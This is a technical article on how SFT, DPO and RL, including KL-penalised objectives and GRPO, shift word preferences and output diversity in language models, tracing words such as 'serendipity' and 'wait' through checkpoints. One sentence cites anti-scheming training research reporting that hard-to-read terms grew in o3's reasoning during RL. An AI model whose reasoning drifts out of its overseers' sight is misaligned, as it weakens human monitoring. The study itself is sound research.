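Many forms of preference tuning and RL reward a model for good responses and penalise it for moving away from its starting point, the reference model. If the reference model gives response $y$ the probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the response earns a reward $R(y)$, training looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y) R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

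The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they differ more. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to one, so one adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and sets the derivative for each response to zero:

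$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists also used it well before researchers rediscovered it for language models.

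The new probability is therefore the old one multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. Suppose a word appears in a share $s$ of the reference model's responses, and these responses score $\Delta$ higher than the rest. The share $s^*$ at the optimum satisfies

$$\frac{s^*}{1-s^*} = \frac{s}{1-s}\, e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

With a reward advantage of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.02$, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148. The table shows its effect on three starting points.

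| Responses with the word, before | At the optimum |
|---|---|
| One in a billion | About one in 7 million |
| 0.1% | 13% |
| 10% | 94% |

The reward is the same in every row. In the first row, the word becomes 148 times as likely, but nobody would ever see it. In the second row, a user would notice the change and call the word new, although the base model already wrote it in one response out of a thousand.

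In the formula, a large enough reward advantage can make even a very rare word common. At the same $\beta$, an advantage of about 0.38 would take the one-in-a-billion word to 13% as well. Lowering $\beta$ has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as $\beta$ shrinks, the optimum concentrates on the best-rewarded responses among those that the reference model supports. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that maximising the average reward drives this concentration, and the KL penalty only opposes it.

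The formula describes where training would end if it reached the optimum, and some training has no KL penalty. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, for example, has none (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*). Without the penalty, a rare word stays rare mainly because the model hardly ever samples it.

### What RL samples and what SFT can teach

RL can only reward what the model writes. If a word has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a response, the chance that it appears at least once in 100,000 responses is

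$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

Olmo 3's RL uses roughly 105,000 prompts. One pass through them, with eight responses to each, would have a 57% chance of producing the word at least once. A single occurrence leads to one small update, which favours the word only if the response containing it scores above its group's average. The chance of producing the word can rise during the run if other updates make its usual contexts more common. But it often stays low, which may be why Kou and colleagues found zero-RL runs that never start writing "wait".

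SFT has no such limit, and the difference shows up in the size of the updates. When the next word of an example answer is $w$, and the model gives it probability $p$, SFT pushes up the score behind that probability in proportion to

$$1 - p$$

In RL, the expected push at the same position is proportional to

$$p \, A_w$$

where $A_w$ is the average advantage of responses that use $w$ there. At $p = 10^{-6}$, SFT pushes with almost full strength and RL, on average, with a millionth of the advantage. DPO can also raise words that the model never samples if other models wrote the preferred answers, as they did for Olmo 3.

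How easily SFT introduces something new depends on how often the examples repeat it. Fortier, Chen and West tested this with metaphors in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026). They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general question-and-answer examples plus 30 metaphors on unrelated topics, then asked it 100 times each for a metaphor about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For every topic except hope, the model favoured one image, such as a river for time, although none of the images it was likely to use had appeared in the examples.

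In further runs they added one metaphor for each topic, written as an answer to the exact prompt they later used in the test. When the added metaphor used the image the model already favoured most, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's new metaphors. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1% to 12%. The last set of added metaphors compared each topic to food, as in "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". The model didn't pick up any of the food images, and still compared time to a river in 48% of responses.

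Fortier and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that one SFT example is enough to strengthen an existing habit, while a new habit that competes with it needs several. When they repeated the implausible metaphor about time five to seven times in the training set, still less than 1% of the examples, the model learned it. Their conclusion that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one is therefore too strong. They tested repetition for only one topic, with a small training set, so the numbers don't carry over directly to an SFT stage with millions of examples.

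### "Serendipity" in the One-Word Census

Parikh followed a single word through all these stages in *The One-Word Census*. One of his 96 prompts asks the model to pick a word without giving a category. Across the 105 models, 46% of the answers to this prompt were "serendipity". The next most common were "apple", "ephemeral", "hello" and "lantern", and there were only 122 different answers.

Word frequency doesn't explain the choice. "Serendipity" ranks 113th of the 122 words by frequency in ordinary text. Across all the prompts, the models' most common answer was also the word used most in ordinary text, among those they gave, in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is more common in text than "carrot", but accounts for 4 of the models' 828 vegetables. The models also don't just repeat what people say first. Parikh compared 20 categories with surveys in which people listed examples, and the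 models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. "Oak" makes up 95% of the models' trees and 31% of people's first answers.

To find out where the preference for "serendipity" came from, he asked each checkpoint of OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word 200 times:

| | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Serendipity" | 0 of 199 | 27 of 198 (14%) | 7% | 2% |

SFT made the word the model's most common answer, and DPO and RL then made it less common. The rise at SFT and the overall fall from 14% to 2% are both much larger than chance would produce. The drops from SFT to DPO and from DPO to RL are each only a little over two standard errors, so each stage's share of the fall is less certain. A researcher with only the base and final checkpoints would have compared 0 occurrences with about 4 and could easily have concluded that post-training had no effect on the word.

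Finding "serendipity" in 0 of 199 base-model answers doesn't show that SFT introduced it, because the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Multiplying the odds by 148, as in the earlier example, would raise 1.5% to 69%. A few hundred sampled answers therefore can't distinguish a word with negligible probability from one for which the model has a latent preference.

Probabilities are more informative here. When Parikh ranked about six common answers per category by probability, the OLMo 3.1 32B base model and its SFT checkpoint each put the overall favourite first in 68% of categories. Chance would give 17%, and the other base models he tested reached at least 56%. So in most categories the base model already preferred the answer that finished assistants give. But the 68% may cover different categories in the two models, and the figure doesn't show where "serendipity" ranked in the base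 model, so the word could still be an exception.

A base model's preference may come from machine-written text as well as from human writing. Some of the Olmo 3 base model's preferences, for example, may come from the machine-written text in its mid-training data. Ranking the same candidates with the checkpoint from before mid-training would help to separate the two sources.

The model's preference for "serendipity" may come from its training data. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, or about one in 5,400. Some of these examples teach the model to use software tools, including one that returns a random word. That tool returned "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. Another language model invented the tool's outputs, so the examples may have passed on that model's preference. Parikh presents this as a correlation and suggests testing the explanation by fine-tuning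 an open base model with and without these examples.

Between the base and SFT checkpoints, the model may have trained on more than those 2.15 million examples. The number of examples and the tool-use data match Olmo's Instruct models, and Karouzos and colleagues report that SFT for the 7B Instruct model started from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. If the developers built the 32B model the same way, the word could also have come from the reasoning model's examples.

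The result for "serendipity" doesn't extend to smaller models. OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B never gave the word in 50 attempts at any stage. The broader pattern is more consistent. The next table shows how often each checkpoint gave the overall favourite across all 96 prompts, with 20 answers per prompt.

| | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
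| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

SFT is the largest step in every row, although part of it reflects the base models' failure to answer the prompt at all.

### Reading a preference from probabilities and prompts

Ranking candidates by probability works for any word with plausible alternatives. The researcher puts each candidate after the same text, adds up the log probabilities of its tokens, and sorts the results. Standard software for multiple-choice benchmarks scores answers in much the same way. The method can detect a preference for a word even when the model has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of writing it. Finding that preference by sampling would take a very large number of samples.

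A word can rank high among a few candidates and still be improbable. "Delve" could come first of six verbs with a probability of one in a million if the other five are even less likely, so the probability should be reported along with the rank. Words of several tokens also tend to score lower than words of one token.

Likelihood scores also partly reflect how common words were in pretraining. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on different collections of text and found that models scored higher on a benchmark when the word frequencies in their training text were closer to the benchmark's. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting a word's log probability in a neutral context from its log probability in the context being tested. If "explore" is ten times as likely as "delve" in the neutral context but only twice as likely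 after "In this paper we", the base model has a relative preference for "delve" in that position.

Researchers can also compare token rankings before and after tuning by running text that the tuned model wrote through the base model and recording how the base model ranks each token. Suppose the tuned model writes "crucial" in 50 places. If the base model ranks the word second or third in most of them, tuning needed to make only a small change. If it ranks the word in the thousands, tuning made a much larger one. Both models see the same preceding text, so the comparison works even if the base model wouldn't have answered the question. But that text is already in the tuned model's style, which can make the base model more likely to use the tuned model's vocabulary than it would be in its own text.

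A third approach is to look for a prompt that brings out the preference. Fortier and colleagues had three base models complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". With this prompt alone, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. When they added the assistant-like opening "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its completions, while OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. These few words of context made the base models nearly as repetitive as tuned ones.

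This shows that a base model can have a strong preference that plain sampling misses. But different prompts bring out different preferences. When Fortier and colleagues instead gave the model a few example metaphors about nature, its metaphors shifted toward images such as mist, seeds and fog. They also found that the Llama base model's favourite image was not always the favourite after tuning. A researcher who tries enough prompts will probably find one that makes the base model use the word, so it is better to choose a few prompts in advance and test them on comparison words too.

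Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, primed a base model with another model's reasoning. They used the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model and a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces from R1. On the problems of MATH-500, the base model reconsidered an earlier step in only 0.6% of cases, and sometimes with other words, such as "Reconsider". The fine-tuned model did so almost every time. The test had three steps:

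1. The fine-tuned model solved a problem, and the researchers found a place where it wrote a reflection word such as "wait".
2. They cut the solution just before that word and gave the question and the truncated solution to the base model.
3. They checked whether the base model continued with a reflection of its own.

It did in 18.6% of cases. The base model therefore gave reflection a substantial probability in contexts it hardly ever produced itself. Fine-tuning may have increased the count partly by making the model write such contexts.

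Zhu and colleagues infer that models acquire the ability to reflect in pretraining. Their experiment shows that the base model could continue in this way without further training. But the inserted reasoning was also an example of a particular style, and base models are good at continuing a style. As a control, one could cut the solutions at places where the fine-tuned model did not write "wait" and measure how often the base model writes it there. If that rate is also close to 18.6%, the base model is mostly continuing the style, not responding to a place that calls for a second look. The gap between 18.6% and nearly 100% is large, so much of the habit at the original cut points came from fine-tuning. That fine-tuning was SFT on another model's traces, so the result is weak evidence about what RL would have done to the same base model.

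### Which stage narrows a model's output

A favourite word is one example of a wider loss of variety, in which a model gives similar responses each time it gets the same request. Researchers disagree about which training stage causes most of this loss, and they measure it in different ways.

Two studies suggest that SFT makes a model's responses more alike. Fortier and colleagues collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests from the SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints of four OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models. They converted each response to a vector that represents its meaning and measured how similar the vectors were. Responses were already very similar after SFT, with most requests scoring above 0.7, where 1 means identical. The later stages increased the similarity only a little. The study didn't test a base model, so it can't show how much of the similarity SFT caused.

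*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) compared base models with later checkpoints on 15 tasks, such as naming a random digit. Each task was introduced with 100 different openings, from "drum roll... your lucky number is:" to formal phrases. The base models of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 answered differently depending on the opening, with one leading mostly to 7 and another to 1. After SFT, the models gave nearly the same mix of answers whatever the opening, and this mix closely resembled what one of the 100 openings had produced in the base model. DPO and RL then made the answers that were already common in that mix more likely.

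On this account, SFT selects one of the base model's many habits and later training concentrates it. Samanta and colleagues searched 100 base-model mixes for the one closest to the SFT result, so their method partly produces the match that serves as evidence for selection. With only ten digits, one mix might be fairly close by luck. For random numbers from 1 to 500, the pattern held only in part, and the later stages didn't concentrate probability on the expected answers. For open-ended tasks such as naming a colour, they couldn't find a matching base-model mix.

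Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the narrowing of answers to DPO instead. He put questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to each checkpoint ten times and counted how often all ten answers were close enough in wording to form a single group. In a series of models built on Mistral 7B, the share of such questions was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Because the count includes only questions where all ten answers fell into one group, it could miss a large narrowing at SFT, such as a drop from ten groups to two. The effect was also much weaker in another series, Tülu 3, where the figure was only 0.5% after all post-training.

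DPO looks more important when the measure is how similar models are to each other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares the responses of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 at the same training stage. The average distance in meaning between the models was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RL, so DPO removed about a third of the difference that remained after SFT. A model can become more like other models without its own responses becoming much more like one another, which may explain part of the disagreement.

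The training data seem to matter at least as much as the method. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks from three series of Olmo 3 7B checkpoints and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Series | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
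| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think series, nearly all the narrowing happened at SFT, where the examples came from only two other models. The Instruct series used more varied sources, kept more diversity at SFT and lost more at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues therefore suggest that the make-up of the data determines where the narrowing occurs. They only compared existing checkpoints, so other differences between the series could contribute.

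The SFT stage for Instruct made responses more varied. It started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had 38% of the base model's diversity, and ended at 62%. The −38 for Instruct is the change from the base model, not the effect of this stage. Even within Olmo 3, then, SFT does not always narrow output.

RL-Zero kept most of the base model's diversity, but RL can narrow a model severely in the area it rewards. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on mixtures of mathematics data in which each set of worked solutions had its own recognisable format. They then used RL to reward correct answers to school mathematics problems. Within the first pass through the problems, the models usually settled on one format and almost stopped using the others.

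RL did not always make the base model's most common format dominant. In one run, the base model wrote 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in another called TinyGSM, and RL made TinyGSM dominant. By the KL formula, with $\beta = 0.001$, the value in Zhao and colleagues' main run, an accuracy advantage of about half a percentage point would be enough at the optimum to change the ratio of TinyGSM to the other format from 28:62 to 99:1. When they raised $\beta$ to 0.01 in a model with three formats, some solutions still used a second format after RL.

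But RL didn't always amplify the more accurate format either. When they doubled the amount of the rival format in pretraining, the base model produced a similar mix of formats, and TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate. This time the model converged on the rival format during RL, and overall accuracy fell. So a pattern's share of the base model's output and its reward advantage aren't enough to predict whether RL will amplify it.

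These results are compatible with the 93% for RL-Zero. Zhao and colleagues tracked formats on the kind of problem that RL rewarded, while Karouzos and colleagues averaged differences in meaning over many tasks, including story writing. RL-Zero's training did not reward story writing, and the model kept almost all its diversity there.

A model's answers can also become more alike in meaning while their wording becomes more varied. On a set of story prompts, the diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the final Think model, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A model can also become more uniform overall while using a favourite word less. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the average spread of answers across Parikh's prompts shrank at both DPO and RL, and "serendipity" fell from 14% to 2% over the same two stages.

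## Following reflection words through a reinforcement learning run

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, is the best-known example of a model that seemed to pick up "wait" during RL. The company trained it by zero-RL from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, on mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. The release paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), describes an "aha moment" in training, when the model suddenly began to write "wait" much more often while reconsidering its work. The name comes from a partly trained version of the model, which interrupted some algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

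### The counts from R1-Zero

To measure the change, the developers asked three experts for words that signal reflection and merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Over 10,400 steps of RL, the count of these words rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting value. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent, in spikes, after step 8,000.

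Kou and colleagues point out that the developers didn't adjust these counts for response length. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training. If the average response also became five to seven times as long, the ten words were no more frequent per 1,000 tokens at the end than at the start.

The list is also broad because it includes "but" and "however", ordinary connectives that a solution contrasting two cases will contain even if it reconsiders nothing. Kou and colleagues trained three small Qwen models by zero-RL and looked at sentence openings that can introduce a revision. "However" made up at least 99.6% of these openings in every model, and none of the models wrote "wait".

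They also counted DeepSeek's ten words in OLMo 3 RL-Zero, this time per 1,000 tokens. Subtracting the rate of "wait" from the total gives the combined rate of the other nine.

| Rate per 1,000 tokens | Base model | Middle checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten words | 13.7 | 17.0 | 25.8 |
| "Wait" | 4.9 | 8.0 | 12.4 |
| The other nine | 8.8 | 9.0 | 13.4 |

The ten words together became 1.9 times as frequent. Nearly all of the increase up to the middle checkpoint came from "wait", and the other words became more frequent only later. We can't infer adjusted counts for R1-Zero from the table because OLMo 3 is a different model with a different recipe, but the table does show that a total for ten words can hide large differences in how each word's frequency changed during training.

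A change in the training settings makes it harder to interpret the timing of the rise of "wait" in R1-Zero. At step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that length and accuracy jumped as a result. "Wait" became frequent at about the same point. Longer responses contain more of every word, and a higher limit also lets repetitive loops run longer. A single response that repeated "wait" as every fourth token up to the new limit would add more than 16,000 occurrences, enough to produce a spike by itself.

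A word that was nearly absent at first probably also became more frequent per token. Measuring the increase would require the per-token rate and the share of responses containing the word, both before and after step 8,200.

### GRPO and the KL penalty

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that many later projects adopted. GRPO compares each response with the others to the same question, much as Olmo 3's training does, but also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

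$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each question. If four of them are correct and earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big]$$

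Here $\rho_i$ is the response's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Raising $\rho_i$ for good responses and lowering it for bad ones increases the sum. The clip limits how much the objective can gain from changing any one response's probability before the model writes new responses, so a single batch can't alter the model too much.

The last term is the KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, estimated here from a single response. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the reference and the current model give the response, then

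$$D_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001, so the penalty on any one word is small. If a word has become 148 times as likely as in the reference model, each occurrence adds at most about 5 to $D_i$. The resulting penalty is at most about 0.005, compared with an advantage of 1.73 for a correct response in the example above.

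DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty never held R1-Zero close to its base model for long. A word that doubled in frequency during each of ten such periods would end up about a thousand times as common, even though the current model would never use it more than twice as often as its reference model.

### Other runs, with rising and falling counts

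*SRPO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), named after its training method, reports a similar rise in a model from the Chinese company Kuaishou. The developers started from the Qwen2.5-32B base model and dropped the KL penalty because they expected good reasoning to look very different from the base model's text. They searched the responses for 14 expressions in three groups: rechecking ("recheck", "rethink"), hesitation ("wait", "but", "maybe", "aha") and exploring alternatives ("another way", "hold on"). Few responses contained any of these expressions at first, but the number grew during training.

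Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of self-verification. But a response counts if it contains even one "but", so longer responses can raise the count by themselves. They found that training on mathematics, which made up the first 840 steps, made responses longer. Kou and colleagues found almost no "wait" in two other zero-RL models trained from the same base, so words such as "but" and "maybe" may account for much of the rise.

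The choice of training problems can change the direction of the curve. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on 1,209 mathematics problems and, in separate runs, on copies of a single problem. Training on one of these single problems, a question about the wind pressure on a sail, raised the model's MATH-500 score from 36.0% to about 74%, close to the score after training on the full set.

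Wang and colleagues then searched the models' answers to six mathematics benchmarks for "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate". In the two single-problem runs they plotted, these words became more common, especially after about step 1,250. In the run with 1,209 problems, they became slightly less common. The word counts moved in the same direction as response length in all three runs. However, the lengths are from responses to the training problems and the counts are from benchmark answers, so dividing the counts by the lengths wouldn't give a valid rate.

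The reward alone probably doesn't explain the late rise. Before step 100, the model was already solving its one training problem almost every time, so most groups contained only correct responses and had advantages of zero. The training objective also included an entropy term, which encourages the model to spread its probability over more possible next tokens and still affects training when the advantages are zero.

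From about step 1,300, the responses to the sail problem became longer and more varied, and by step 1,860 they mixed the correct calculation with multilingual gibberish. The benchmark answers remained readable. The entropy term may have made "recheck" and similar words more common without any reward for rechecking. Counting the words in a run without that term would test this.

Step numbers are not comparable between these studies because one step used 512 responses for R1-Zero, 1,024 for the single-problem runs and 8,192 for *SRPO*. "Wait" became frequent in R1-Zero at step 8,000, after training on about 4.1 million responses. The *SRPO* run reached that number of responses at step 500. The words in the single-problem runs began to rise after about 1.3 million responses.

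### "Wait" in models that already used it

Kou and colleagues followed "wait" through RL in several models that already wrote the word before RL began. The OLMo 3 base model, for example, had learned it in mid-training. The table gives the rates per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500 problems.

| Model after RL | Starting point | Before RL | After RL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero 7B | Base model | 4.9 | 12.4 | 2.5 |
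| MiMo-7B RL-Zero | Base model | 4.95 | 6.62 | 1.3 |
| OLMo 3 Think 7B | SFT and DPO | 3.9 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think 32B | SFT and DPO | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| MiMo-7B RL | SFT | 3.77 | 6.65 | 1.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | SFT | 1.56 | 2.58 | 1.7 |
| Light-R1-14B | SFT | 3.77 | 4.01 | 1.1 |

OLMo 3 RL-Zero shows the largest increase. Its rate peaked at 17.0 at step 1,900, and accuracy rose from 52% to 85% over the run. The size of the increase depends heavily on the sampling temperature, but "wait" became more frequent at every temperature that Kou and colleagues tried.

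The fall after step 1,900 is less certain than the rise. At the final checkpoint, the rate varied between sampling seeds with a standard deviation of 1.55. If the rate at step 1,900 varied as much, the difference between two single measurements would have a standard deviation of about 2.2, and the observed drop of 4.6 is only about twice that. The highest of several noisy measurements also tends to be above the true rate. The word probably became less frequent, but perhaps by less than the measured drop. We also don't know how quickly the rate fell, because the developers didn't document the step number of the released checkpoint.

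In the two OLMo Think models, RL followed SFT and DPO and changed the rate of "wait" only a little. Under the same sampling settings, the 7B model's rate was 4.8 at the end of SFT. DPO lowered it, and RL then raised it by a slightly smaller amount. The 32B model's rate fell from 4.5 to 3.8 at the middle RL checkpoint, then rose to 4.2. The combined count of DeepSeek's ten words also changed little during RL at 7B, from 11.4 to 11.6.

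There is only weak evidence that RL had less to change in these models because they were already good at the task. The 7B Think model solved 90% of the MATH-500 problems before RL and 91% after it, and a model that makes fewer mistakes produces fewer groups with both right and wrong answers, and so gets fewer updates. But the problems used for training may have been much harder than those in MATH-500. In MiMo, "wait" became 1.8 times as frequent during RL, even though the SFT checkpoint already solved 85.6% of the problems and RL raised that only to 87.6%.

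MiMo, Phi-4 and, more weakly, Light-R1 also show that RL after SFT does not always produce changes as small as those in OLMo. MiMo's two runs started from quite different rates, 4.95 and 3.77, and finished at almost the same one. Its RL recipe may push the rate of "wait" toward a certain level regardless of the starting point, but with only two endpoints, the match could easily be a coincidence.

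Words other than reflection words can also become more frequent during RL. Kou and colleagues cite *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) for the finding that unusual, hard-to-read terms became more frequent in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 over RL.

### A second recipe from the same base

Kou and colleagues tested whether OLMo 3 RL-Zero wrote "wait" more often because RL tends to increase the word's frequency in any model that already uses it, or because of something in its particular training recipe. They trained the same OLMo 3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, once with a KL penalty and once without, and evaluated the resulting models exactly as they had evaluated the released checkpoints. The table gives the rate of "wait" as a multiple of the base model's rate.

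| Run | Step 200, all responses | Step 400, all responses | Step 400, finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released OLMo 3 RL-Zero | 1.24 | 1.58 | 1.70 |
| Own GRPO, $\beta = 0.001$ | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| Own GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

By step 400, the model in the released run was writing "wait" more than one and a half times as often as the base model. The model trained without a KL penalty wrote it less often than the one in the released run, and the two runs' 95% intervals don't overlap at either step.

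The run with the penalty is harder to classify. Before evaluating it, Kou and colleagues decided to count a lower confidence limit above 1.2 as amplification, and an interval that included 1 or lay wholly below 1.2 as no amplification. Over all responses, the interval was 0.91 to 1.04, which meets the criterion for no amplification. Among finished responses, it was 1.05 to 1.22, which meets neither criterion, so they recorded the outcome as undetermined.

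The missing KL penalty can't explain why the released run differed, because Olmo 3's own RL has no such penalty either. Kou and colleagues didn't vary the other differences one at a time, such as the training problems, the length limit and the number of responses per step. Their runs were also short. The released run's rate rose more after step 700 than before it, and we don't know what rate the new recipe would have reached by then.

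### Planting the word and training it away

All the comparisons above start from models that picked up "wait" along with a great deal of other training text. To control how a model acquires the word, Kou and colleagues planted it themselves:

1. They took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model that practically never writes "wait".
2. They fine-tuned it on 512 short, correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens.
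3. They trained this model with GRPO for 400 steps and counted again.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted in writing that RL would make the planted word more frequent. Instead, 400 steps of RL removed it entirely, with no occurrences in 3.1 million tokens. Over the same steps, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6% and the average response shrank from 2,466 to 767 tokens.

Given the shrinking, another possible explanation is that "wait" disappeared only because it was common in long responses. Responses in this experiment could be at most 3,072 tokens long, and 48.4% of the fine-tuned model's responses hit that limit before reaching an answer, so they earned no reward. RL therefore strongly favoured shorter responses.

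Three further results address this.

- **Finished responses.** Among responses that reached an answer, the rate also fell to zero, from 6.91.
- **Fewer planted solutions.** After fine-tuning on only 64 solutions, the model wrote "wait" 1.60 times per 1,000 tokens, and just 18.5% of its responses hit the limit. RL again removed the word almost completely, leaving 2 occurrences in 2.5 million tokens.
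- **A higher limit.** Kou and colleagues repeated the main experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. They decided in advance that if finished responses kept at least half of their original rate of "wait", the earlier loss had come from the length limit. If they kept less than a fifth, RL was acting against the word itself. They kept 0.03%, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%.

Kou and colleagues conclude that the control rules out length as the cause. This is slightly too strong, because 23.3% of the fine-tuned model's responses still hit the higher limit and received no reward. But that share fell only to 18.6% during RL, while "wait" practically vanished. Pressure to finish within the limit may have contributed, but it seems unlikely to explain the near-total loss of the word.

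Training can act against a word that isn't part of the reward, because GRPO lowers a word's probability if responses containing it score worse than others in their group. For instance, the model may have written "wait" most often when it was already going wrong. The final accuracy doesn't seem to depend on the word. A model fine-tuned on the same solutions with "Next," in place of "Wait," reached 66.6% under the higher limit, and at the end of the run it didn't write "wait" once in 8.2 million tokens.

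The "Next," version also shows that only part of the loss was specific to "wait". Under the original limit, RL cut the planted "Next," to 12% of the rate it had after fine-tuning, so a sentence opener learned from 512 examples seems easy to lose, whatever the word. But "wait" disappeared completely, and in the runs planted with "wait", "Next," became almost five times as frequent as this happened, so the model did not simply stop using openers.

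It is unclear how far the result applies to other models. The planted solutions were correct and worked equally well with "Next," or no opener at all, so "Wait," mostly served no purpose. RL would be more likely to keep the word in a model where it often introduces a useful correction. The OLMo 3 base model, for example, kept most of its uses of "wait" when Kou and colleagues trained it with their own GRPO for the same number of steps, so GRPO doesn't always remove the word. But OLMo 3 is also larger and learned "wait" from far more text, and the experiments don't separate the effects of these differences.

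### What the curve for one run can show

Each released OLMo and MiMo series comes from a single training run. Repeating a run with the same recipe but a different random seed could change the curve considerably.

One reason is that RL trains on the model's own random output. Suppose 0.1% of a model's responses contain a certain word. At 512 responses per step, the word turns up in about one response every two steps. The word becomes slightly more or less likely depending on whether those few responses happen to be correct, which affects how often the model produces it for the next update. These chance differences could make two runs diverge. A word that already appears in most responses gives RL much more evidence from the start, so its frequency should vary less between runs early in training.

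Ma and colleagues repeated each of their runs with vision language models and found that response length was highly sensitive to the random seed. The number of reflection words changed with length in their experiments, so it probably differed between seeds too. They recommend averaging the curves of three independent runs, but even three may leave much uncertainty. If a word became 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 times as frequent in three runs, the average would be 2.5 times, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 5.

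The result also depends on which checkpoint is last. In a run that Kou and colleagues started from the Qwen3-4B base model, the rate of "wait" rose from 0.02 per 1,000 tokens to 0.08 at steps 100 and 200, then fell to 0.03 at step 400. Someone who stopped at step 200 would have reported that RL quadrupled the word's rate. Kou and colleagues used two training seeds only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without planted words, and both runs ended with no "wait". That makes the absence more credible but doesn't show how much a rise like OLMo's would vary between seeds.

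The OLMo 3 RL-Zero curve therefore supports the claim that "wait" became more frequent during this RL run and that the recipe can produce such an increase, but not that it usually does. The rise in MiMo makes it more plausible that zero-RL often multiplies "wait" when the base model already uses it, but two runs that started from OLMo's own base model and used a different recipe show that this doesn't always happen. Repeating the released run with two or three new seeds, even for only the first 400 steps, would show whether results vary more between those recipes than between seeds.

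## Finding the stage at which "wait" entered

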